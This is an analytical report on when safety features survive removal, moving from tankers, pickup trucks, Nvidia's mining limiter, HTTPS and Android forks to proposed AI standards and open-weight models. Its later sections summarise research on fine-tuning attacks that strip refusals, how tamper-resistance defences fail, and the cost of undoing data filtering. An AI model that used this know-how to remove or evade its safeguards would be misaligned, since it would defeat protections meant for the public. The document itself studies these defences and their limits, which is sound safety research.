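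Dennis Bryant, a consultant on maritime regulation, blames this partly on the equipment. Bryant (2010) argues in *In Defense of Environmental Regulations* that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency responsible for MARPOL, raised the standard for new separators without setting a date for replacing old ones. Ships could therefore keep using machines that work badly and push engineers into practices that may break the law. His column gives no cases or counts, so it does not show how common bypassing is. Still, it is plausible that a feature that works badly gives people an extra reason to get around it, and the Alaskan truck owners made a similar complaint.

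Bryant contrasts this with double hulls, which put a second wall between the cargo and the sea. Before 1990 only a few owners had built tankers this way, and they were at a disadvantage against cheaper ships. Then the United States required double hulls on new tankers trading to its ports, and MARPOL added a similar requirement. By 2010 owners had retired almost all single-hull tankers, and most of the opposition had faded once every owner faced the same cost. A crew cannot bypass a double hull, and an owner would need a shipyard to remove one.

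### A speed limit inside a graphics card

In early 2021, graphics cards were in short supply, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant earning it by running huge numbers of calculations. Nvidia wanted to keep some cards for gamers, so it gave its new RTX 3060 a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed. No law required this, but Nvidia had the same problem as a regulator, since it wanted a feature to keep working in the hands of owners who would earn more without it. Several layers of security were supposed to make the limiter unhackable, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

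About a month after launch, Nvidia itself partly disabled the limiter by releasing a developer version of its software that lacked some of the limiting code, as Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the software because it was a genuine Nvidia release. Nvidia withdrew it, but people already had copies that would keep working indefinitely. Some protection remained because the software did not run on Linux, the operating system that large miners preferred, and some of the other checks still worked.

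Nvidia then put limiters on nearly all the cards in the same series. Within weeks, programs restored some of them to 70 or 80 per cent of their full mining speed, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced a program that restored full speed. TechRadar had no card to test this on, but The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) cites a video in which the program appeared to work.

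The limiter may still have been worth having. It took almost a year for anyone to defeat it completely, and by then Ethereum was moving to a system that needs no mining, so there was less and less reason to remove it. Delaying removal can be enough when the gain from it will not last. An AI chip might have better protection than a consumer graphics card, but weak protection did not cause Nvidia's mistake. Any limit that the maker can change with a software update also depends on the maker never releasing the wrong update.

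### When an owner keeps the feature

The condition below is an illustration made up to compare these cases, not a result from the literature. Let *g* be what an owner gains in each period from removing the feature, and *T* the number of periods in which the owner will go on using the product. Removal costs *s* once. In each period there is a chance *q* that a gatekeeper notices, and the owner then loses *L*. Over the whole time, removal brings in *gT* and costs *s* + *qLT*. Dividing by *T*, the owner keeps the feature if

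*g* ≤ *s*/*T* + *qL*

The first term on the right is the cost of the work spread over the time in which it pays off, and the second is the expected penalty per period.

Mitchell puts the running cost of segregated ballast tanks at $1,500 per voyage. A tanker owner who stopped using them would save that amount, so *g* is 1,500. If a port detains a ship it catches, and the delay and repairs cost the owner $100,000, then, ignoring *s*, removal stops paying once *q* reaches 1,500/100,000, or 1.5 per cent a voyage. Over 200 voyages at that risk, the owner would save $300,000 but would on average face three detentions costing $300,000 in total. The chance of at least one detention would be about 95 per cent.

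That is a small share of voyages for the ports to catch, and the share they need may be even smaller. If a detention forces the owner to put the feature back, the savings stop, so removal pays less than the condition suggests. However, $1,500 may understate the gain from removal, because a converted tank could carry cargo. If removal were worth $10,000 a voyage, the ports would have to catch one voyage in ten.

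An owner who is still ordering the ship could leave the tanks out and save their purchase price as well. The gain is then about $26,500 a voyage over the same 200 voyages, and ports would have to detain the ship on more than a quarter of those voyages to cancel that gain. They could probably do so, because missing tanks are easy to spot.

Adding *s* helps to explain why old tankers might keep their tanks when inspection is weak. If conversion costs $300,000, *s*/*T* is $1,500 per voyage over 200 voyages, which leaves the owner no reason to convert even if nobody inspects the ship. With only 40 voyages left, the owner would keep the tanks even if conversion cost just $60,000. Removal pays best early in a product's life, when there is more time to recover the cost. That fits EPA's finding that half of the stripped pickups lost their controls by the age of three, although younger trucks also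 gain more per year because they cover more miles.

For a pickup owner, the expected penalty is small. Suppose removal is worth $500 a year and the owner risks the maximum fine for an individual, which was $4,819 in 2020. The expected fine would exceed the benefit only if the chance of being fined were above about 10 per cent a year. Federal enforcers concentrate on sellers, so an owner's real chance is probably far lower. At 1 per cent, the expected fine would be $48 a year.

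Most owners evidently do not strip their trucks, even if the 40 per cent estimate is right, though one might expect them to on those numbers. The gain varies, and for someone who drives to work and back it may be close to nothing. Some owners obey the law because it is the law. The condition describes an owner who thinks only about money. Among other owners, a standard can last with little enforcement as long as the feature comes with the product and does not annoy them much. The share of trucks stripped also seems to vary by state, as EPA estimates that owners in North Dakota had stripped about 26 per cent of the trucks recent enough to have controls, compared with about 14 per cent in Maryland.

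Miners faced no expected penalty for removing the limiter from Nvidia's cards, so only the difficulty of removing it stopped them. A mining card never has to enter a port for inspection, as ships do, and Nvidia could not fine its owner. According to Smith, an RTX 3060 without the limiter earned about $5 a day in profit, so halving its speed cost a miner at least $2.50 a day, or $75 a month.

### One removal, many copies

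The condition assumes that each owner pays for removal separately. If one person can do the work and *m* owners can use the result, each owner's share of the cost is *s*/(*mT*), which shrinks quickly as *m* grows.

Suppose that defeating the mining limiter took $1 million of programmers' time, and that doing so gained an owner $75 a month per card for 36 months, or $2,700. No one with a single card would pay $1 million for that, but if the cost were split across 370 cards, it would be about $2,700 each, the same as the gain.

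| Cards that use the same program | Cost per card per month | Gain per card per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $27,778 | $75 |
| 100 | $278 | $75 |
| 370 | $75 | $75 |
| 10,000 | $2.78 | $75 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.03 | $75 |

Making the limiter ten times harder to defeat would raise the break-even number from 370 cards to about 3,700, which is still small for a consumer product. The owners don't have to organise, because a company can develop the workaround and recover its costs from them. NiceHash promoted its program by telling miners they would earn more with it, and the makers of truck software charge per vehicle.

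Not all of the cost can be shared, however. Even after the software exists, somebody has to remove the filters from each truck. A garage can only strip so many trucks in a week, and every customer is a possible witness. Spurlock admitted to tampering with at least 20 vehicles and received probation and a $32,000 fine, or at most $1,600 a vehicle. On a tanker, hardly any of the cost can be shared. The drawings from one conversion might help with the next ship of the same design, but the yard still has to cut steel each time. By contrast, each extra user of a mining program or an altered open-weight model only has to download it.

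For any proposed AI safety feature, how much of the removal work must be repeated on each machine matters more than whether the feature is hardware or software. The graphics card was hardware, but its limiter stopped working for everyone who could get hold of a file. If a determined laboratory needs a month to defeat the protection on one chip and another month for the next, the protection could hold against most users. If the first month's work produces a program that runs on every chip of that model, the difficulty of the first break hardly matters.

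Copying does not change the other half of the condition, *qL*, and it can make suppliers of the removal easier to find. EPA traced 28 companies through their sales records and bought suspected devices to test, which it could do because the sellers had to reach customers. The users are harder to find. A truck owner who buys a program does not have to advertise, and someone who downloads a free one leaves no sales record. Once removal costs next to nothing, a feature that people gain from removing will stay in place only if a gatekeeper keeps checking for it and can impose a loss that matters to the person using the altered product.

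## Which software standards hold even though anyone can change the code?

Once one person has worked out how to remove a feature from software, removing it takes everyone else almost no effort. By the removal condition, a software standard should therefore fade as soon as people gain from dropping it. Some standards do fade. The film industry and the law both supported copy protection on DVDs, but programmers defeated it about three years after the first discs went on sale. Yet nearly every web page that people open now arrives encrypted, although no treaty requires it and anyone can rewrite the programs that do the encrypting. The two standards differ mainly in who checks that they are followed.

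### Forks and protocols

Many programs that carry internet traffic are open source, meaning their developers publish the code and let others reuse it. Anyone who dislikes a feature can make a fork, a copy of the code that they change and develop separately. Starting a fork takes minutes, but how much trouble it causes them later depends on what they change.

Programs on different machines communicate through a protocol, an agreed set of messages that each side sends in an agreed order. If a developer makes a modified copy of a web browser, called a fork, and changes only the colour of its buttons, every website still works. If the developer instead deletes the code for encrypted connections, most websites will redirect the fork to an encrypted address that it cannot open. The fork's users lose most of the web, even if nobody fines the developer or notices the change. The developer could write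 a new protocol, but it would be useless until websites supported it too.

### Encrypted web pages

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Without encryption, anyone along the route, such as whoever runs the wifi in a café, can read the page or insert something malicious. Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that the share of pages opened in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from between 30 and 45 per cent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 per cent by about 2020.

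The owner of a website decides whether to encrypt it, and a visitor's browser can tell immediately. For years Chrome only labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure". *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people overlook the label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data. In October 2026 Google extended to all users a default setting that makes Chrome ask for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site.

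Google could hardly have shown a warning before every unencrypted page in 2015, because it would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and users would have learned to click through it or moved to another browser. Now only about one page load in 50 is unencrypted, and Chrome does not repeat the warning for a site that the user visits at least every two weeks. According to Google's early figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), nearly 95 per cent of desktop users saw no warning in a given week. Ports were similarly free to enforce the tanker standard once most tankers had segregated tanks.

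The strict check cannot explain why encryption spread, since the share of encrypted pages had levelled off about six years earlier. Free certificates and the milder label are more likely causes. The check can still reach the sites that have not switched. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic and concluded that many could switch without much difficulty but had never paid attention to it.

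The check also skips private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because many networks use the same addresses and nobody can prove they own one. Users can click through the warning or turn it off. An unencrypted site therefore loses only some of its visitors, whereas a tanker without the right tanks can lose access to a port.

### Public certificate logs

Encryption does not protect a visitor who has connected to an impostor. Each website therefore presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many such authorities, and a dishonest or hacked one can issue a certificate for a site that never asked for it. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued such certificates. MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide for web developers, lists the breach among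 the events that led to public certificate logs in 2013.

A certificate authority now sends each new certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to recording the certificate. The operator computes a single fingerprint from all the log's entries. Deleting or altering an old entry changes the fingerprint, and people who kept the earlier one can notice. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates that nobody at the site ordered. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it will have trouble keeping it secret.

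Browsers make logging compulsory in practice. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs, a longer one needs three, and at least two different companies must run those logs. An authority can issue an unlogged certificate without breaking the policy, but the certificate won't work in Chrome, so a website has no reason to buy it. Google's rules for authorities have also required logging since June 2026, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*.

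When Chrome began enforcing its Certificate Transparency policy in 2018, the US government warned in *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* that people would get connection errors on federal intranet sites that did not comply. The government had to meet a browser company's condition even on some of its internal sites.

Firefox began enforcing Certificate Transparency on desktop computers in February 2025. The change carried very little risk because other browsers had already forced websites to comply. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told website operators that a site that worked in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox.

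The logs have security weaknesses. Firefox takes its list of trusted logs from Google, which gives one company a great deal of influence. Browsers accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate without checking that the log ever added it. Keeler largely agrees with critics that the security gain is weak for such a complicated design. Any copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs stops enforcing the rule.

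A programmer can fork Chrome's open-source code and delete the certificate check. That exposes the programmer to false certificates, but websites still have to satisfy everyone else's browsers. Few users would want to delete the check anyway, because it protects them. Owners of pickup trucks and mining cards, by contrast, made or saved money by removing required features.

### Android and Amazon's fork

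Google publishes the source code of Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, and anyone may build a product from it. But a company that wants to use the Android name or include Google Play, Google's app store, must first make its device compatible, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Google publishes the requirements and a free suite of tests that manufacturers can run. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview* explains that the aim is for compatible devices to run any app that outside developers write with the standard Android tools.

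Passing Android's compatibility tests does not guarantee a manufacturer a licence for Google Play, and Google typically checks a device itself before granting one. A manufacturer that departs from the requirements can still use Android's code but loses Google Play and the other services that Google does not publish. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) put Google Play's share at more than 90 per cent of apps downloaded on Android devices. It also described how more users attract more developers, whose apps attract more users. The Commission left China out of its market analysis. Google Play does not operate there, and manufacturers sell Android phones with other app stores, so losing Google Play does not disadvantage them in that market.

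From 2011, Amazon's Fire tablets ran Fire OS, a fork of Android with Amazon's own app store instead of Google's. Developers had to make separate versions of their apps for it, which limited the choice of apps, according to Cyprus Mail's *Amazon plans to launch first Android Fire tablet next year* (2025). The Fire Phone of 2014 failed partly because it relied on Fire OS, and Amazon wrote off $170 million. The tablets sold in the millions, but Amazon typically priced them at or near cost and made its money from films, books and other services.

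In October 2026 Amazon announced new tablets that run standard Android with Google Play (Lilly, *Amazon Extinguishes Fire Tablets With New Android Alexa Models Supporting Google Play*, 2026). Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's hardware business, said that "Google Play was a necessity, end of story" (International Business Times, *Amazon Drops the Fire Name and Launches Alexa Tablets*).

Google's contracts had also worked against the fork. Manufacturers that wanted Google's apps had to promise not to sell any devices running an unapproved version of Android. The European Commission found that this had stopped several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices, whose sales might have attracted more developers. The Commission ordered Google to end the practice in 2018, and in July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion in *Google Android* (2026).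 Amazon kept Fire OS for another eight years after the order and still went back to Google's store, so the contracts were probably not the only reason, although by 2018 the fork may have been too far behind to recover.

Sales figures are inconclusive. According to Expansión's *Alexa+ llega a las tablets de Amazon para competir con el iPad* (2026), Amazon's share of the tablet market fell from 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.9 per cent a year later. But Amazon was about to replace its tablets, so the drop may only reflect lower sales of the old models.

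Tom's Guide's *Fire Tablets are dead* points out that Amazon's tablets are adopting Android while its Fire TV sticks are leaving it. A likely reason is that a television stick needs only a few streaming apps, while people expect a tablet to run almost anything. If so, Amazon follows the shared standard only where it would lose customers by leaving.

In the EU case, Google argued that it needed the contracts to stop Android from splitting into incompatible versions. The Commission replied that Google could have required compatibility on devices that carried its apps, without restricting what other devices a manufacturer sold. Under the ruling, a dominant company may set reasonable conditions for using its store, but it may not use the store to suppress forks sold without it.

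### Copy protection on DVDs

Film studios wanted to let people play DVDs but not copy them. They encrypted the films with the Content Scramble System, and manufacturers could get the keys only by agreeing to build players that prevented copying. Every licensed player, including programs that ran on home computers, had to contain a key. In 1999 programmers worked out the method from one of these programs and published software that unlocked the discs. The next year the studios won a court order in the United States against a website that distributed the software, but copies kept circulating.

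Someone who plays a disc at home has the film, the key and the program that enforces the rule. The studios could not change the lock on existing discs, and playing one required no further transaction that they could refuse. The licence still bound manufacturers, who needed keys and wanted to avoid lawsuits, so the standard lasted among companies that sold players even after it had failed among their customers.

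Streaming services have more control because their servers issue a key for each film and can refuse a device that fails their checks. Even then, a viewer can record what appears on the screen.

### What a counterpart can check

The cases support a distinction between features that others check before dealing with someone and features that affect only the owner's copy. Website encryption and DVD copy protection are both software and easy to remove. But the next visitor's browser will detect that a website's encryption is gone, while nobody else has reason to check whether a DVD's owner has removed its copy protection.

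However, each machine can check only what passes between them. A browser can confirm that a connection is encrypted and that the certificate comes with proof of logging, but not whether the site's owner will sell the visitor's data. Fraudsters encrypt their sites too. A standard for what happens inside the other machine therefore needs some way to inspect that machine.

Remote attestation offers a limited way to hold software to a standard. One machine gives another cryptographic proof of what hardware or software it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a secret key into a chip and certifies that the key is genuine. As the machine starts up, the chip records a fingerprint of each program. The other machine then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The other machine verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of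 approved software. Because the number is new each time, the first machine cannot replay an old answer. Changing one character of a program changes its fingerprint, and changing one weight in an AI model would change the model's fingerprint too.

A bank's Android app can use a Google service to check whether a phone is a certified device with unaltered software, and the bank can refuse service if it isn't. The owner is free to alter the phone but may lose access to the banking app. Similarly, a hospital that sends patient records to a remote AI model could confirm that the server was running the exact version the hospital's staff had tested.

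Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so an approved model with a hidden flaw would pass every time. It also depends on the chip keeping its key secret. Researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors more than once, and anyone who has a stolen key can sign false statements until the manufacturer cancels the key. Attestation also gives whoever keeps the list of approved software the power to shut out competitors, as Google did by contract. Finally, it works only if somebody asks for it, so a person who runs a model on a home computer and reads the answers never has to prove which software they used.

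### Sorting the proposed AI standards

By this reasoning, whether a proposed AI standard can last as software depends on whether outsiders have an occasion to check compliance and something to withhold from those who don't comply.

| Proposed standard | Who can check | What they can learn | What someone without the feature loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification of AI agents | The website that the agent visits | Who runs the agent | Access, if the site turns away unidentified agents |
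| Provenance marks on content | The platform where someone posts it | Which tool made or edited the file | Little, while most genuine content has no mark |
| Signed models | The company that downloads or hosts the model | Whether the file is the one its publisher released | Customers who insist on the original |
| Cloud-hosting rules | The cloud provider | Who the customer is and, with attestation, which model is running | Rented compute |
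| Refusals in a privately run model | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions for a user, such as browsing websites or placing orders. An agent can identify itself by attaching a cryptographic signature to each request, which nobody can forge without the operator's key. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, set up a working group on such signatures. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to recognise them, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began to sign its requests. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on standards for agents, whose scope includes agent identity.

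The signing technology works, but an operator may prefer to hide that its agent is not a person. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same right to visit the shop as the customer. If websites refused every unsigned request, they would block people, who send most of them. Chrome could wait until unencrypted sites had become rare, but human visitors will not become rare unless agents replace them. Signing is therefore more likely to spread if websites give signed agents benefits that unsigned visitors do not get, such as faster access or permission to pay.

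Provenance marks have a similar weakness. The best-known format, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of how a file was made or edited, but the record is easily lost when people copy the file or a platform processes it. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with these marks to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers the video was not real. The platforms could have checked the marks but apparently had too little reason to.

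Some governments are starting to require platforms to check files for marks that show their origin. Since September 2025, China has required platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels that identify AI-generated content. California passed a law in October 2025 that will require large platforms to detect and display provenance data from 2027. These laws should help with files that still carry a mark. But an unmarked file could be an altered fake or an ordinary photograph, so platforms cannot refuse it unless most genuine content is marked too. Marks that cameras add to genuine photographs are more likely to last than labels on AI-generated content, because news photographers gain credibility by keeping them, while people spreading fakes have a reason to remove the labels.

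Signing a model protects companies that want the original. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a system for signing model files, and Nvidia now signs models in its own catalogue. A company can check the signature before it runs a model and reject the file if someone has altered it since it was signed. Someone who wants an altered model will skip the check, or download one that another person has altered and signed under a different name. That signature is also valid, because it proves who published the file, not how the model behaves.

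A cloud provider has the strongest position of the four, since it owns the machines and can switch a customer off. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models, but the proposal had not become a final rule by the end of 2025. Even a provider that knows its customers may not know what they run, because some cloud services encrypt customers' data and programs so that the provider cannot read them. The provider could then use attestation to identify the running model, but only if it has a list of models to compare it with. Even a slight change gives a model a new fingerprint that is on no list. The provider would have to either refuse all unknown models, including the many that customers have adapted for harmless purposes, or run them knowing that some may be dangerous.

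Refusals are different because their place in the table depends on where the model runs. For a closed model, the developer is the counterpart to every request. Someone using an altered copy of a published model may still face a counterpart when connecting it to a website, a bank or a rented server, because each of those can check identity or refuse service. On a private computer, the only remaining obstacle is whatever the developer managed to build into the weights.

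## Can safety features survive in a model whose weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards included in them are those trained into the model. The developer can't filter what people do with their own copies or cut off those who break its rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable any safeguard that runs outside the model. A developer can publish a screening program alongside the model, which a school or hospital may find useful, but it protects only those who choose to run it.

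A model learns from a vast amount of text, some of it about dangerous subjects, before safety training starts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites an argument that safety training often leaves the model's abilities in place and only suppresses them with a "wrapper". If so, a user who trains the model further only has to remove the wrapper, which takes much less work than teaching the subject. A trained refusal would then be more like a ship's oily water separator, which a crew can pipe around, than its segregated ballast tanks, which are built into the ship.

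### Altering 21 models

Researchers who design defences have usually chosen their own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models. Five were versions of an 8-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama 3 family that other researchers had hardened against alteration. The team altered each model in nine ways. Two imitated a user adapting the model for a harmless purpose, six imitated a user trying to remove its refusals, and one changed the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing the weights. For each of the 189 combinations of model and method, a search program tried 40 settings and kept the one that raised harmfulness most.

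A setting counted only if the altered model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This cap matters because heavy alteration can damage a model so badly that it is of little use, even if it agrees to every request. Without the cap, one model with 8 billion weights fell from 59 per cent on the test to 18 per cent.

An automatic grader scored each model's answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. These are the highest scores from as many as 360 attempts per model. This is a fair test of a safeguard because an attacker can also keep the best attempt. An attacker would not have needed much luck, since those undefended models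 averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the deliberate alterations.

The score measures how well refusals held up, not how much real harm the answers could cause. An answer can be specific and convincing but wrong, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions. A high score also doesn't always mean that a working safeguard failed, because one Mistral model scored 0.64 before anyone altered it. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer, and probably had limited specialist knowledge.

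Hossain and colleagues ran a few trials on larger models. Under one kind of alteration, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and a Qwen model with 32 billion scored 0.86, against 0.81 for a smaller one. The trials covered only one or two kinds of alteration, but they give no sign that refusals become more robust as models grow. The same score should also matter more in a larger model, because its refusals withhold more knowledge.

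The hardened models did little better. The most successful defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test before anyone altered it, compared with about 45 per cent for the original. That loss corresponds to a very high cost of complying in the ten-state example. The team also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood all the alterations while keeping the model capable.

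### Why the claims and the tests disagree

Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the research literature. Designers of defences often report that a hardened model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when outsiders test such models, the best defences last only several hundred training steps.

Part of this gap comes from counting in different units, steps and examples. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after a small batch of examples. At eight examples a step, 500 steps use 4,000 examples, so a claim of a few thousand examples can be consistent with the outside tests. A claim of 40,000 examples would be about ten times too high.

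The rest probably comes from who chooses the test. Designers tend to check a defence against the kind of attack they designed it for, and an outsider has no reason to stick to that. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe an earlier study of two defences in which changes as small as a new random seed or different training data overturned the original conclusions. In their own, simpler study, they tested what happens when the attacker does exactly what the designer expected and then keeps going.

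### Training a model to resist alteration

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences and found two broad strategies. Some try to make harmful training ineffective, so that the model goes on refusing. Others let harmful training work but tie it to the model's general ability, so that the model becomes useless as it becomes harmful. Several defences in both groups rest on the same calculation. Before release, the developer looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

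*L*(θ) + λ*R*(θ′)

*L*(θ) is low when the released model refuses dangerous requests and does ordinary work well. The weights after a simulated attack are θ′. *R*(θ′) is high under the first strategy if the attacked model has become harmful, and under the second if it is still useful. The number λ sets how much quality on ordinary work the developer will give up for resistance to attack.

The developer has to simulate the attack many times while adjusting θ, so the simulated attack that produces θ′ is short, sometimes a single step. A real attack that runs for thousands of steps produces weights quite different from θ′, and the calculation does not cover them. Other defences protect the model against any sufficiently small change to its weights or internal signals, but they too fail when the change is larger.

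Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran one harmful training recipe on each defended model at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps, and measured harmfulness and general ability during training. Harmfulness rose in every run, by an average of 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale. In one defended Llama 2 model, it rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while general ability also improved. On Llama 3.1, at the highest speed, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

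Harmfulness rose in every run, but the smallest increase was only 0.022. The best result came from a defence that trains refusals under small disturbances to the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. On a model called Zephyr, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every speed. But the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 on tests of general ability at release, compared with 0.664 for the original, so every honest user would have received a much weaker model. With the same defence on a Qwen model, harmfulness peaked at 0.363, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the run, which might well have led an attacker to give up.

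Each run used a single random seed and the same harmful examples, so other seeds or examples could give different figures. A longer attack might also have broken the Zephyr defence. It would be hard to change the fact that the developer finishes the defence before release and the attacker then decides how long to train. If the defence holds for 1,000 steps, trying 2,000 takes very little extra compute.

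### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also avoid teaching the model the dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of terms to flag documents that might bear on biological weapons. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training collection. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which put the harmless ones back. Even with that second program, filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

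The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on stand-in biology questions, which are related to weapons but harmless. They also showed substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times what the team got from defences added after training. This is probably because there was no added safeguard to remove, so the further training had to teach the subject.

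Ten thousand steps still isn't much training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented chips if suitable text is already available.

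That proviso may be the strongest part of the defence. The documents and questions that the *Deep Ignorance* team used had cost their makers over $200,000, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to put together than a harmless stand-in, though nobody has measured how much harder. But only one person or group has to do the work, as with the program that unlocked Nvidia's mining cards.

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody who has found the passage could read it without a model's help, so the model adds less. It could still help by combining and explaining sources. A separate defence, which disrupts how the model processes harmful subjects, stopped models from using such passages, but no combination of defences held when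 testers both supplied the passage and trained the model further.

Filtering seems to work better for harms that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from training data did not consistently increase resistance in other researchers' models. They suspect that a willingness to insult people or go along with a bad request doesn't depend on particular facts. Computer security raises another problem, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even in biology, the results depend on how the filtering is done. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering that OpenAI applied to its open-weight model gpt-oss appeared to be ineffective, though developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure why.

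### Does filtering get stronger as models grow?

If filtering got much harder to undo in larger models, the small prices above would be a poor guide to the models that matter most. Rathi and Radford (2026) examined this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and filtered out individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) rather than whole documents.

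The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the model did about as well as one trained with 1/30 of the computation. Both methods set larger models back by a larger factor.

Resistance to further training was less impressive. In models with 1.8 billion weights, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* reported a far larger advantage, although the two teams used different models, subjects and rival defences. Undoing the filtering also took less text, relative to the original training, as the models grew.

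Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found the opposite trend in that share using models that read protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting things about those proteins and hardly affected the rest. They then gave the models the missing sequences and measured how much computation it took to restore the lost ability. The dollar prices for the two smaller models below use the team's rate for a rented chip, about $3.30 for each billion billion operations.

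| Weights in the model | Computation to restore the ability (billion billion operations) | Approximate price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $13 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The model in each row has a little over four times as many weights as the one above it. The price rose by a factor of 9 to 16 at the first jump and 3 to 6 at the second. If the price grew only in proportion to size from 3 billion weights onwards, restoring a filtered ability in a model with a trillion weights would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. That would deter a curious individual but not a company or a criminal group, and if 1,000 people downloaded the result and split the cost, each would pay at most $26. This calculation extrapolates very far from results on small protein models, so it can only suggest that size alone is unlikely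 to protect the safeguard.

The team trained each model only once and measured how well it predicted properties of proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. The sequences were also public, so the price leaves out any cost of obtaining them. One finding favours filtering: the models mostly had to train on proteins from a given family of viruses, rather than from other families, to become good at predicting them. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest that governments or database owners could restrict access to the most dangerous data. Anyone trying to undo the filter would then have to get around those restrictions, even though nobody controls access to the model itself.

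### Losing a safeguard by accident

People who adapt an open-weight model can lose its safeguards unintentionally, whereas the removal condition assumes that owners take a feature out because they benefit from doing so. For example, a law firm might train a published model on its own contracts, find that it drafts better, and never discover that it has also become more likely to help with something dangerous. The firm would lose the safeguard even though it gained nothing from the loss.

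Hossain and colleagues found that the two harmless kinds of adaptation raised harmfulness scores with little loss of ability. For one undefended Llama model with 8 billion weights, scores averaged 0.35 after harmless adaptation and 0.85 after deliberately harmful adaptation. Both averages use the most damaging of 40 settings, so 0.35 is closer to what a careful firm might see if it were unlucky than to what it should expect.

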